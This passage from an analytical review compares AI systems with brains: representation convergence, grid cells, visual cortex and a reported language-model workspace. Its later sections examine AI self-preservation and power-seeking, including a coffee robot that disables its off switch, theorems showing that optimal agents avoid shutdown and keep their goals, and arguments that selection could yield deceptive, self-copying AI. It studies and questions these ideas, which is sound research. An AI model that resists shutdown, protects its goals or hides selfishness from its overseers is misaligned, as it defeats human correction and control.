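Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, because the chance level of overlap doesn't depend on width. They concluded that networks' representations become more alike in which items are neighbours but not in their overall arrangement, and named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

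### Larger samples

With only 1,024 items to choose from, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very near, so two models might both pick the only other picture of a car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of items to as many as 15 million. With that many, the models can make different but reasonable choices. A vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

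The overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but more than 99 per cent of the nearest neighbours differ. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger sets. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1 per cent of items instead of the nearest ten, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable.

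Vision and language models therefore agree on broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. To test whether the captions had left out too much detail, Koepke and colleagues generated descriptions of up to 500 words. The match improved with longer descriptions but levelled off at between 100 and 250 words, still well below the match between two vision models.

They also checked whether the trend reported in 2024 holds for newer language models, since those in the original study are now several generations old. Among newer models, those that do better on reasoning tests no longer match vision models more closely, although the trend partly continues if ability is measured by how well a model predicts text.

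### The dispute over global convergence

By the summer of 2026, the evidence seemed to favour the view that separately trained networks share neighbourhoods rather than an overall arrangement. Two papers from the autumn have reopened the question.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) pointed out that earlier comparisons had changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers all the items and depends on distances. The paper added a measure that covers all the items but ignores exact distances. It counts the links two models share in their minimum spanning trees, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items.

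This overlap survived calibration in all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size. It fell steeply when You and colleagues also required the models to agree on the lengths of the shared links. In a fairly strict version of this test, a 10 per cent difference in length cut a link's contribution by about 60 per cent, and roughly 35 per cent of the original overlap remained. The researchers concluded that models agree on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart the items are.

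In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) weakened the first part of that conclusion in *From Plato to Aristotle*. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the pairs of models they studied, these links made up about 88 per cent of the links that the two models shared, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeats the local one. The remaining links matched more often than chance would predict, but their match rate showed no clear trend as models grew.

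Shi and colleagues also questioned whether calibration had removed the trend in CKA. The chance level of CKA differs between layers, and calibrating the highest score subtracts a threshold close to the largest of these chance levels. In one family of language models, this changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers, either the middle ones or the last, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families they tested.

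This doesn't establish global convergence either. The family with the dramatic reversal contained only three models, so chance could easily have produced a trend that strong. The results also depend on how researchers prepare the numbers. In another family, scaling them differently changed the middle-layer trend from 0.70 to −1.00. Shi and colleagues seem right to conclude that the question remains open.

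They attribute at least part of the collapse in larger samples to a stricter test, because the ten nearest neighbours among 15 million items are much closer than the ten nearest among 1,024. The test is stricter, but two vision models still did fairly well on it, so the failure of vision and language models to pass it is informative. Rough agreement about which things belong together has held up in every test so far.

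### When the starting point decides

Shi and colleagues also asked why two runs of the same training might produce different distances between the same items. They studied a linear autoencoder, a very simple network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. One run might produce compressed numbers twice as large as another's and use weights half as large to reconstruct the input. The outputs would be identical, so both versions would fit the data equally well. Scaling some of the compressed numbers more than others also changes which items are close together.

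In their experiments with ordinary gradient descent, the starting parameters determined the amount of stretching. None of the 48 pairs of runs agreed closely on neighbours or distances at any finite sample size, and more data didn't help. With weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, the runs agreed reliably once each had about 4,000 examples.

So the outcome depended on the starting point under one training procedure and was repeatable under another, and the developer chooses the procedure. This result doesn't fully carry over to more realistic networks. When Shi and colleagues trained image classifiers on 250,000 images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours even without weight decay, contrary to their prediction.

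### What similar representations imply about behaviour

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether networks that represent the world alike also answer alike, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Across 14 language models, the average similarity between pairs, measured by CKA, was 0.875 in the earlier layers and 0.274 in the later ones, after the point where a simple classifier could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. Except in mathematics, the models were slightly more similar on problems that most of them got wrong than on problems that most got right.

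A high CKA in this study is hardly evidence that the models learned the same thing, because untrained networks with random parameters scored 0.864 against each other, while trained ones scored 0.612. Usama and Chang also compared representations of thousands of numbers each using only a few hundred problems, and CKA is most inflated under those conditions.

Two other results together give better evidence. Shi and colleagues found that language models with 410 million parameters, trained from different seeds, kept almost the same neighbour overlap as the number of items grew from 256 to 16,384, so the models share fine structure as well as broad categories. Yet van der Wal and colleagues found that such models agreed only moderately in their answers.

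Even identical representations don't guarantee similar behaviour. Suppose the last layer of a chess network turns its representation of a position into a score for each move, and we reverse the sign of every weight in that layer. The earlier layers are unchanged, so any comparison of them would show a perfect match, but the network now prefers the worst moves. The reverse happened in the autoencoder, where runs with different distances between items could produce the same outputs.

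Similarity scores also can't determine what a representation is about, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out. If part of a network responds to horses and also to cows in fog, it might represent horses and make occasional mistakes, or it might represent "horse or foggy cow". A second network with the same pattern of responses would match it perfectly in either case.

Similarities between networks' representations are least informative about their goals. A network that protects people and one that harms them would both benefit from an accurate representation of what hurts people, so evidence that capable networks represent the world alike is not evidence that they will have the same goals. These similarities could still help researchers examine networks. A researcher who had found how one network represents deception might find the same pattern more quickly in another,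 but would then have to test how the second network uses it.

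## Whether trained systems arrive at the cognitive forms of animals

Separately trained networks may resemble one another only because they share designs and data, so their similarity doesn't show that they resemble brains. To test whether they do, researchers record brain activity in animals and look for the same patterns in trained networks.

A prediction about AI based on brains succeeds if a trained system develops a form known from brains that researchers neither built in nor selected for. Researchers can build a form in through the architecture or, less visibly, through the training target. They select for it when they try many designs and report only the ones that look like a brain. The form also needs a strict definition, because random activity will match a loose one.

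### Grid cells

In 2005 a Norwegian group led by May-Britt and Edvard Moser described neurons called grid cells in the rat's entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires when the rat is at any of many points on the floor, and these points form a hexagonal lattice. Place cells, which are in the hippocampus, typically fire in only one or a few places. Grid cells come in groups called modules. Within a module, the lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only in position.

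*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the evidence that grid cells help with path integration, which is tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. For example, mice with disrupted grid cells become worse at it.

A corridor with 60 positions shows why modules are useful. With one place cell per position, an animal needs 60 cells. With three modules whose patterns repeat every 3, 4 and 5 positions, it needs only 12, and each position still activates a different combination. When the animal takes a step forward, the next cell in each module becomes active, wherever the animal is. A random code could also use few cells, but the animal would have to learn separately how each combination changes with each step.

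Researchers have recorded grid cells in rodents, bats, monkeys and humans. These are all mammals and probably inherited the cells from a common ancestor, so grid cells have only one known origin in biology. This makes the inference from evolution to AI weak in this case. A network that developed grid cells by itself would be the second known origin.

### Networks trained to navigate

Two groups reported such networks in 2018. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a network of 100 units to calculate a simulated animal's coordinates from its speed and direction, with penalties for large weights and high activity. Some units became active at regularly spaced points. Others responded to walls, as border cells in the entorhinal cortex do. These units appeared earlier in training, as border cells mature before grid cells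 in young rats. But in a square arena, the regularly spaced points usually formed a rectangular lattice, whereas a rat's form a hexagonal one even in a square arena. Cueva and Wei suggested checking whether rats raised only in square rooms would have square lattices.

In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) trained a larger network to produce the activity of simulated place cells and of cells that signal which way the head is facing. They applied dropout to one layer, silencing a random half of its units at any moment. Of that layer's 512 units, 129 passed a test for hexagonal patterns. The proportion stayed near 23 per cent across 100 retrainings, but no grid-like units appeared without dropout or a similar constraint.

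They then built the network into an agent that learned to find goals in mazes and outperformed a human expert. Silencing its most grid-like units hurt its performance more than silencing others, so those units were useful to this agent, but that doesn't show whether training on navigation generally produces them. Ben Sorscher and colleagues later objected that the units were no more grid-like than blurred random noise.

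### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration while varying the architecture, the training target and other settings. Most learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few contained even one unit that passed the test for activity like a grid cell's.

Whether grids appeared depended on the training target. Networks trained to output coordinates did not develop them, and neither did networks trained to output place cells with a simple bump of activity. (Schaeffer and colleagues don't list Cueva and Wei's penalty on activity among their settings, so this was not an exact repeat.) Grids did appear when each simulated place cell had a bump surrounded by a ring of suppressed activity, but only if the sizes of the bump and ring were within a narrow range. Real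 place cells have no such ring, their bumps vary in size, and many fire in several places. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated cells these realistic features, the networks still tracked position but the grids disappeared.

Any pattern is a sum of waves of different lengths. A simple bump consists mostly of long waves, with steadily less of the shorter ones. Adding a suppressed ring makes one wavelength dominate, so a network that has to reproduce many such bumps does best by using waves of about that length. Three sets of equal waves that cross at 60 degrees add up to a hexagonal lattice. The width of the bump also determined the spacing of the lattice, so the researchers had built much of the result into the target.

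Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that grids emerge robustly exactly when existing theory predicts. Their theory, set out in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, also explains why the units' activity must not go below zero. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues maintained in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023) that grids almost never form unless researchers insert them by other means. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), they concluded that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

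The two sides agree more than the exchange suggests, since both think grids require special conditions. But "robustly" seems too strong. In one search inside the range where the theory allows grids, only one of 1,086 runs did better than the standard successful setting, and two runs that differed from that run only in random seed did poorly. Schaeffer and colleagues have the more important result for forecasting, because someone who knew only that a network was good at path integration would have been wrong to predict grid cells.

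### What a grid is good for

Dorrell and Whittington think the field has almost settled on an explanation. They optimized codes for position directly, with few neurons available, and varied what the code had to do. With a linear objective, moving the representations of two positions further apart keeps improving the score, even if the positions are already easy to distinguish. Those gains run out with a nonlinear objective, so optimization instead separates positions that are still easy to confuse.

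| What the code must do | Linear objective | Nonlinear objective |
|---|---|---|
| Encode position | Place cells | Cells that fire at several irregular places |
| Encode position and allow path integration | One module of grid cells | Several modules of grid cells |

When neurons are plentiful, place cells are best in all four cases. A grid cell fires the same way at every point on its lattice, and the other cells in its module can't distinguish those points either. This is a serious flaw in a code for position, worth accepting only when neurons are scarce and the same updating rule has to work everywhere. An AI developer can usually add more units, so an artificial navigator may not face the conditions that make grids worthwhile.

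Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several modules of grid cells emerge as the best solution. Both use the nonlinear objective, which their own group proposed long after biologists had discovered the modules. The work is therefore a good candidate for an explanation of grid cells, but not a successful prediction of them. Most theories of this kind predict that firing in three dimensions will form a densely packed, regular lattice, but recordings from bats and rats moving in three dimensions show irregularly scattered firing.

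Networks that develop grid cells also seem to track position differently from brains. In the brain, cells that respond to both position and direction of movement appear to shift activity from one grid cell to the next. Standard recurrent networks instead rely on units that are active in stripes across the floor, and they can track position without their grid cells. Similar patterns of activity can therefore come from different mechanisms.

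Heading, the direction an animal faces, is a better case for convergence. Theorists in the 1990s proposed that a ring of neurons tracks it, with a bump of activity that moves around the ring as the animal turns. Researchers later found such a circuit in the fruit fly, and the same model describes head-direction cells in mammals. In 2020 Christopher Cueva and colleagues trained networks to track heading and found two groups of units much like those in the fly, one that holds the current direction and another that shifts it. The researchers supplied the circle by using the sine and cosine of the angle as the training target, but the division of labour developed during training. The striped units in the position networks belong to rings of the same kind, one for each of two directions across the floor.

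### Visual cortex

In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues compared networks with neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing important for recognizing objects. Networks that were better at recognizing objects also predicted the neurons' responses better, and the best one accounted for almost half of the variation that wasn't noise. The group had optimized it to recognize objects, not to match the neurons, so the match looked like convergence produced by the task.

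Part of the resemblance was built in, because these networks apply the same small filters across the whole image and pass the results through a series of layers, a design inspired by Hubel and Wiesel's studies of the visual cortex in cats. The method of comparison also made a close match easier to get. To predict a neuron's responses, researchers find the weighted sum of a network's units that best fits its responses to some images, then test that sum on others. A network whose activity varies in more independent ways gives them more to combine. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that this explains some high scores, and report preliminary evidence from networks compared with the mouse entorhinal cortex.

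By 2023 networks had become much better at recognizing objects, but they had stopped becoming more like the brain. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley and colleagues (2023) found in three experiments that the networks most accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, predicted the activity of inferotemporal neurons worse than less accurate networks did. The more accurate networks relied increasingly on parts of the image that the neurons did not respond to. The researchers then trained networks to rely on the same parts of an image as people do, which improved the match to the neurons without reducing accuracy. High accuracy is therefore compatible with a brain-like strategy, but these networks learned that strategy from human data.

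*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), from the same group, extended the argument to three benchmarks and reported that the resemblance was levelling off on some and falling on others. Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf reached a milder conclusion the same year from more than 600 networks trained under controlled conditions. As networks got larger, their behaviour continued to become more like that of primates, but their match to neurons stopped improving.

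Joséphine Raugel and colleagues, also in 2025, found a more favourable trend within one family of networks that learn from unlabelled images. Larger networks, longer training and training on the kind of photographs people take all increased the match to human brain recordings. The groups' results are hard to compare directly because they used different networks and different measures of the brain, but they show that accuracy alone is not a reliable guide to resemblance. The effect of the photographs suggests why, since monkeys did not evolve to label pictures from the internet, and a network trained to do so can use any cue that predicts the label.

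An older match at an earlier stage of vision has held up much better. Hubel and Wiesel found neurons that respond to edges at particular angles, and the first layer of an image network commonly learns similar filters. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field obtained such filters from a program that had to describe patches of natural images with as few active units as possible, rather than recognize objects. Because different objectives produce similar filters, the filters probably reflect the structure of natural images, which both brains and networks process.

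### A workspace in a language model

According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, most of the brain's processing takes place in specialized systems that work separately and without awareness. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where all the systems can use it. A person can then talk about it, keep it in mind and reason with it.

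In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic reported something similar in the company's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, began by looking for representations that the model was ready to put into words. At each position in a text, the model has a long list of numbers that its layers update one after another. The researchers calculated how a slight change to these numbers at one layer would affect the final layer, both at that position and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

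J = average of (change in final numbers ÷ change in the layer's numbers)

J is a table with an entry for every pair of numbers. Combining J with the model's usual procedure for choosing words gives a direction in the layer's activity for each word in the vocabulary. The method averages effects across texts, so if a small change raised the score for "France" by 3 in one text and by 1 in another, its average effect would be 2. Averaging separates the model's general tendency to produce a word from the peculiarities of one text. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, and they call the activity made up of a few of these directions the J-space. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in any layer.

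The lens often showed words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. While the model worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. These could have been by-products of the calculation, so the researchers also tested whether changing the J-space would change the model's answer. When they replaced "ant" with "spider" in the J-space during a question about how many legs an animal has, the answer changed from 6 to 8.

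In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said that the passage was in French and gave the franc as the country's old currency, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Suppressing the J-space more broadly left the model fluent but impaired its multi-step reasoning. These results are much stronger evidence than a similarity score because they show which tasks depend on the representations.

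### How far the resemblance goes

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. They suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution for flexible processing. They had a stake in the result, since it supports the usefulness of their theory.

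Dehaene and Naccache identify several differences between the model and the brain. Information enters the human workspace suddenly, and nerve signals looping between brain regions then sustain it. The model has no such loops within a single pass through its layers. Later analyses found that the model settles abruptly on one reading of ambiguous evidence, but Dehaene and Naccache still want fuller tests. The J-space also seems to hold more than human working memory. It can hold about 25 words at once, although many overlap in meaning, and the researchers estimate that they amount to around six separate ideas.

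Patrick Butlin and colleagues at Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious, are more cautious about calling what the model has a "workspace". They accept that the model has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with. They are less sure that these form a unified stream, because different representations might become available through separate mechanisms. The lens selects directions that strongly affect what the model says, so it would tend to find influential representations even if they had little else in common. They also point out that the theory requires specialized modules that all receive the same information, and that the experiments have not established that the model has these. Neither they nor Gurnee and colleagues claim to have shown that the model has subjective experience.

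Nobody programmed the J-space, but the developers' choices may have made it more likely. Every layer of this kind of model reads from and writes to the same list of numbers, so the architecture includes a shared channel. Training added the division between a small set of representations used for flexible reasoning and a much larger amount of routine processing. The model may also have copied some of this organization from human text, in which people often report their thoughts and explain their reasoning. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a different model. This makes it less likely that the organization is peculiar to Claude, but it could still have been copied from human text.

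It is also unclear how many times such a workspace evolved. The crows whose neural activity tracked what they reported seeing might have one, but the experimenters could not tell whether its foundations were inherited from a common ancestor.

### The predictions with the best support

The best-supported predictions are about what a system will represent when its data or task allow few alternatives. Edge filters come from the structure of images, and a system that tracks heading needs some way to represent a variable that returns to its starting value after a full turn. In an example from Schaeffer and colleagues, any system that can find ripe apples in colour photographs must somehow represent round red things, but it can spread that representation over its units in countless ways. They therefore expect networks and brains to match more often in what a whole population of units represents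 than in what single units represent.

The activity of single cells and the mechanism behind it are much harder to predict, as the grid cells show. The prediction that AI will generally become more like the brain as it improves is also poor, because inferotemporal cortex is already a counterexample.

A workspace is a more plausible prediction than a hexagonal lattice, since many kinds of system could benefit from storing an intermediate result where several processes can use it. But the evidence so far comes from models trained on human language. Researchers could look for the same division in a network that learned to plan without any human text, using a test that doesn't depend on words. Finding it there would rule out copying from people as the explanation.

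## Self-preservation and resource-seeking in evolved animals and in AI

Nearly every animal avoids things that could kill it, and many compete for food and territory. Whether this is evidence that any sufficiently intelligent system would do the same depends on why animals behave that way.

Natural selection has produced an inherited survival drive in organisms such as mice and bacteria. Mice that fled from owls left more offspring than mice that didn't, and the offspring inherited whatever made their parents flee. A mouse doesn't need a concept of death to do this, or plans that death would interrupt. Even bacteria, which have no nervous system, swim away from some poisons.

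A climber packs oxygen for a high summit partly because she has to stay alive to reach the top. An agent that reasoned this way would protect itself even if it had not evolved a fear of dying. Its survival drive would be derived from reasoning that survival serves some other goal.

Forecasts about AI usually rely on a derived drive, in which an agent protects itself because doing so serves its other goals. Animals are weak evidence for such a drive, because selection would have favoured avoiding death even if having goals never led any agent to protect itself. Self-preservation in animals is therefore about equally probable whether or not the derived drive exists. In the Bayesian calculation used earlier for repeated origins, this makes the likelihood ratio close to 1, so the odds hardly change, even when more species are added.

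The human interest in money is better evidence. Coins are less than 3,000 years old, so selection has had little time to produce a desire for them, yet people with very different aims want money because it helps with most aims. But people also inherit desires for food, safety and status, so their interest in money doesn't show what a mind without such desires would pursue.

### When selection favours self-sacrifice

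Selection doesn't always favour survival. When a worker honeybee stings a mammal, her barbed sting tears out of her body and she dies. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton explained how selection can favour such behaviour. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread through the relatives, because they are likely to carry copies of it. By Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping if

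rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is usually 1/2.

Suppose an animal gives up two offspring so that its full sister can raise five more. Here rb is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which is more than 2, so selection favours helping. For a half-sister, r is 1/4 and rb is only 1.25, so selection works against helping. Counting copies of a gene gives the same answer for the full sister. The helper would have passed a given gene to each of its own offspring with probability 1/2, so it loses one copy on average. Each of its full sister's offspring carries that gene with probability 1/4, so five more of them add 1.25 copies on average.

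A worker ant can do even better by raising her mother's young. If her mother mated with only one male, the young are on average as closely related to the worker as her own offspring would be. She therefore passes on more of her genes if her help adds even slightly more siblings than the offspring she could have raised alone. In 2008 William Hughes and colleagues reconstructed the mating habits of ancestral bees, wasps and ants. In all eight lineages they examined, females had mated with a single male when sterile workers evolved. A sterile worker would have had no offspring, so if she dies from stinging, only the help she would have given later is lost.

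Some animals die for the sake of their own offspring, without helping any other relative. Pacific salmon breed once and die. Suppose a salmon that saved some of its energy could lay 2,000 eggs each time it bred, and had a 5 per cent chance each time of surviving to breed again. It would lay about 2,100 eggs in its life, on average. If a salmon that spends all its energy on one attempt can lay 3,000, selection favours breeding once and dying. In antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, all the males die after their first breeding season because stress hormones wreck their immune systems.

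Selection favours traits that get genes copied. Survival usually helps with this, but not always. If selection ever acts on AI systems, it will likewise favour whatever gets a system copied, which might not include staying switched on.

### The claim that only evolved beings want to survive

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued that people wrongly expect AI to seek dominance because they confuse intelligence with drives that evolution gave animals. In their view, an AI that never had to compete for survival would have no reason to acquire those drives. This would be a good argument if all survival drives were inherited.

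In an online debate that followed, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee and which can disable its own off switch. If there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way, leaving the switch alone gives an expected reward of 0.9 coffees, and disabling it gives 1. The best policy is to disable the switch, even though the robot gets no reward for surviving.

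LeCun answered that designers would add safeguards to the objective. In this example, a penalty of 0.2 for touching the switch makes leaving it alone the better policy. But the designers need the penalty only because the coffee task gives the robot a reason to protect itself. The example refutes the claim that a survival drive requires an evolutionary past, though it doesn't show how common such drives would be in AI.

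### Instrumental convergence, step by step

Two papers made a general argument out of this, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues because it helps to reach another. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share instrumental goals such as survival and gaining resources. With the warning about danger that people usually attach to it, the argument has five steps:

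1. An advanced AI will have final goals and choose its actions for their expected effects on those goals.
2. Its final goals could be almost anything.
3. For most final goals, in most situations, surviving, keeping the same goals and gaining resources would improve the chance of success.
4. A capable AI will therefore try to do these things.
5. It will go far enough to take power away from humanity.

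The next two sections discuss whether training produces agents with goals and, if so, which goals. Even if we grant assumptions about both, the later steps in the argument don't automatically follow.

Step 3 has exceptions, which Bostrom allows for by saying "a wide range" of goals. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or making itself more intelligent would delay the delivery.

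The inference from step 3 to step 4 is weaker than it looks. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve many aims, but he won't try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Some people reply that acquiring resources would have few downsides for a superintelligent AI. Gallow objects that a downside is whatever an agent would rather avoid, so people who regard an AI's desires as unknown can't claim to know what the downsides would be for it.

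Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that step 5 is again a much stronger claim. Money would help him with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI that slightly overvalued green tea would have the wrong goals without being dangerous. For step 5 to hold, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care about something else so much that it outweighed everything people could lose.

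Thorstad doubts that training will produce such an AI, partly because language models understand moral instructions well. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence, because a model can answer a hypothetical question well and still act badly when given a task. A later OpenAI model did act badly in the tests described below.

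Philosophers also disagree about whether an AI would protect its goals from change. The usual argument that it would is that an AI with new goals would stop working towards the old ones. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reply that an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue any of its goals, because the dropped goal is no longer one of them. This may show that dropping a goal isn't irrational, but not that capable agents will often do it, since an agent that compares futures by its present goals will usually prefer futures in which it keeps them.

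### A theorem about shutdown

Step 3 is a claim about most goals, so it needs some way of counting them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, supplied one. In a simple version, a robot can shut down, which leaves it in the state Off for good. Or it can stay on and then choose between two other permanent states, A and B. Only the reward of the final state matters. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be distributed among the three states in six ways:

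| Off | A | B | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four cases out of six. With 99 alternatives to Off instead of two, shutdown would be best in only 1 per cent of cases. The proof of the general result depends on swapping rewards. If a set of rewards makes Off best, exchanging the rewards of Off and A makes staying on better. Every set of rewards that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that favours staying on, so shutdown can't be best in a majority of cases.

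Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the reward an agent could expect from that state, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2. The fork between A and B has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. They also apply the theorem to the video game Pac-Man. Under most scoring rules, including ones nothing like the real game's, the best player avoids dying immediately, because staying alive keeps thousands of other final positions within reach.

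The result about shutdown assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that maximised only its next reward would have no tendency to avoid shutdown. The theorem also assumes that the agent behaves optimally in a finite environment it can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems rarely behave optimally, and Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned behaviour.

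A more serious limitation is that "most" gives equal weight to every way of distributing the rewards, but developers don't distribute rewards at random. Someone who wants the robot to accept shutdown can choose one of the first two rows of the table, however many other rows there are. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage bad behaviour. We can learn from the theorem that there are more ways to reward staying on than to reward shutdown, but not how often developers will reward staying on by mistake.

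### Random desires

Gallow tested the argument by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are random. Unlike the robot in the table, Sia may care about what she does as well as where she ends up. She might want to calculate the digits of π and dislike stopping to seize resources. Gallow proved that, for any single choice between two acts, random desires favour each act equally often.

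Gallow did find some biases in sequences of choices. Suppose that Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two outcomes, or change them in a way that commits her to one outcome. If the values she places on the three possible histories are independent and equally spread, she will keep her desires two times out of three, because doing so leaves two of the three histories open. Gallow therefore considers the preservation of desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Similarly, if Sia can take the first of five prizes or wait to choose among the other four, she will wait four times out of five. He also found a bias towards acts with more predictable results.

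A bias towards keeping choices open can lead an agent to risk its life. Gallow imagines offering Sia, an agent with random desires, a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. If she survives the round, she faces the same choice again. With a limit of five rounds, she has six possible plans, and five of them begin with playing a round. If her desires are equally likely to favour each plan, she will probably play at least once.

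His results agree with the theorem about the robot, because shutting down does close off the robot's choices. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly finds some truth in the idea that agents converge on seeking power, but says that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The idea is more useful for predicting what an agent will do if it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

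Random desires are a poor model of trained AI, as Gallow himself suspects. The tasks people assign all require a system to keep running until it finishes them. We should therefore expect many AI systems to have a derived reason to avoid interruption, but only those with open-ended goals to have a reason to go on existing after a task is finished.

### Whether selection could act on AI

Zador and LeCun assumed that AI doesn't evolve, but the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks disputed this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, some variants leave more copies than others, and copies resemble their originals. Hendrycks argued that AI systems in a competitive market meet all three conditions. He expects companies and governments to hand decisions to whichever systems outperform their rivals',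 and he expects those systems to be deceptive and power-seeking. If he is right, AI could evolve a survival drive.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich grant that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions. Dog breeding satisfies them too, and breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. An animal is domesticated when people control its reproduction, and people still decide which AI systems to train, copy and release. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, because the outcome depends on what the breeders want. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI for lethality.

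Competition needn't change this. Aviation became safer in a competitive market because passengers and regulators punished airlines for crashes. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate, partly because engineers understand little of what happens inside it. They reply that early plant breeders succeeded without knowing about genes, although some of their potatoes were poisonous. The poisonous potatoes seem to me to support Hendrycks's argument more than theirs, because breeders can select only against traits they notice.

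An AI might also hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich answer that this is circular, because the AI would already have to be selfish. But they set instrumental convergence aside, and a drive derived from the AI's other goals could make it selfish without selection. Their argument is good against Hendrycks's mechanism alone, but weaker if instrumental convergence also operates. They agree with him that feral AI systems, which copy themselves without supervision, would be very dangerous.

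Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model cases between domestication and ferality. They treat the running copies of an AI as a lineage. Each copy either uses all its resources to replicate or devotes a fraction c of them to helping people. In most generations, the helpful copies multiply more slowly. But with probability p, a failure hits the whole lineage at once, and people then restore copies, preferably those that helped.

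Helping therefore works as insurance. If people always recognize the helpful copies, and the lineage can't recover by itself, selection favours a helpful share of

p ÷ c

up to a maximum of 1. With a failure in one generation out of 50 and a cost of 10 per cent, the share is 0.02 ÷ 0.1, or 20 per cent. It falls to zero if people distinguish helpful from selfish copies correctly less than about 86 per cent of the time. It also falls to zero if the lineage's ability to restore itself reaches about a fifth of what people provide.

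People can do better by rewarding helpful copies in normal times too. If they identify copies correctly with probability s and give a reward worth a fraction B of a copy's normal output, selection favours helping in every copy when

(2s − 1)B ≥ c

Lo and Zhao compare this to Hamilton's rule, with the reward's accuracy in place of relatedness. At 90 per cent accuracy, a reward of 12.5 per cent of output offsets a loss of 10 per cent. But harsh penalties can backfire by favouring copies that only appear helpful.

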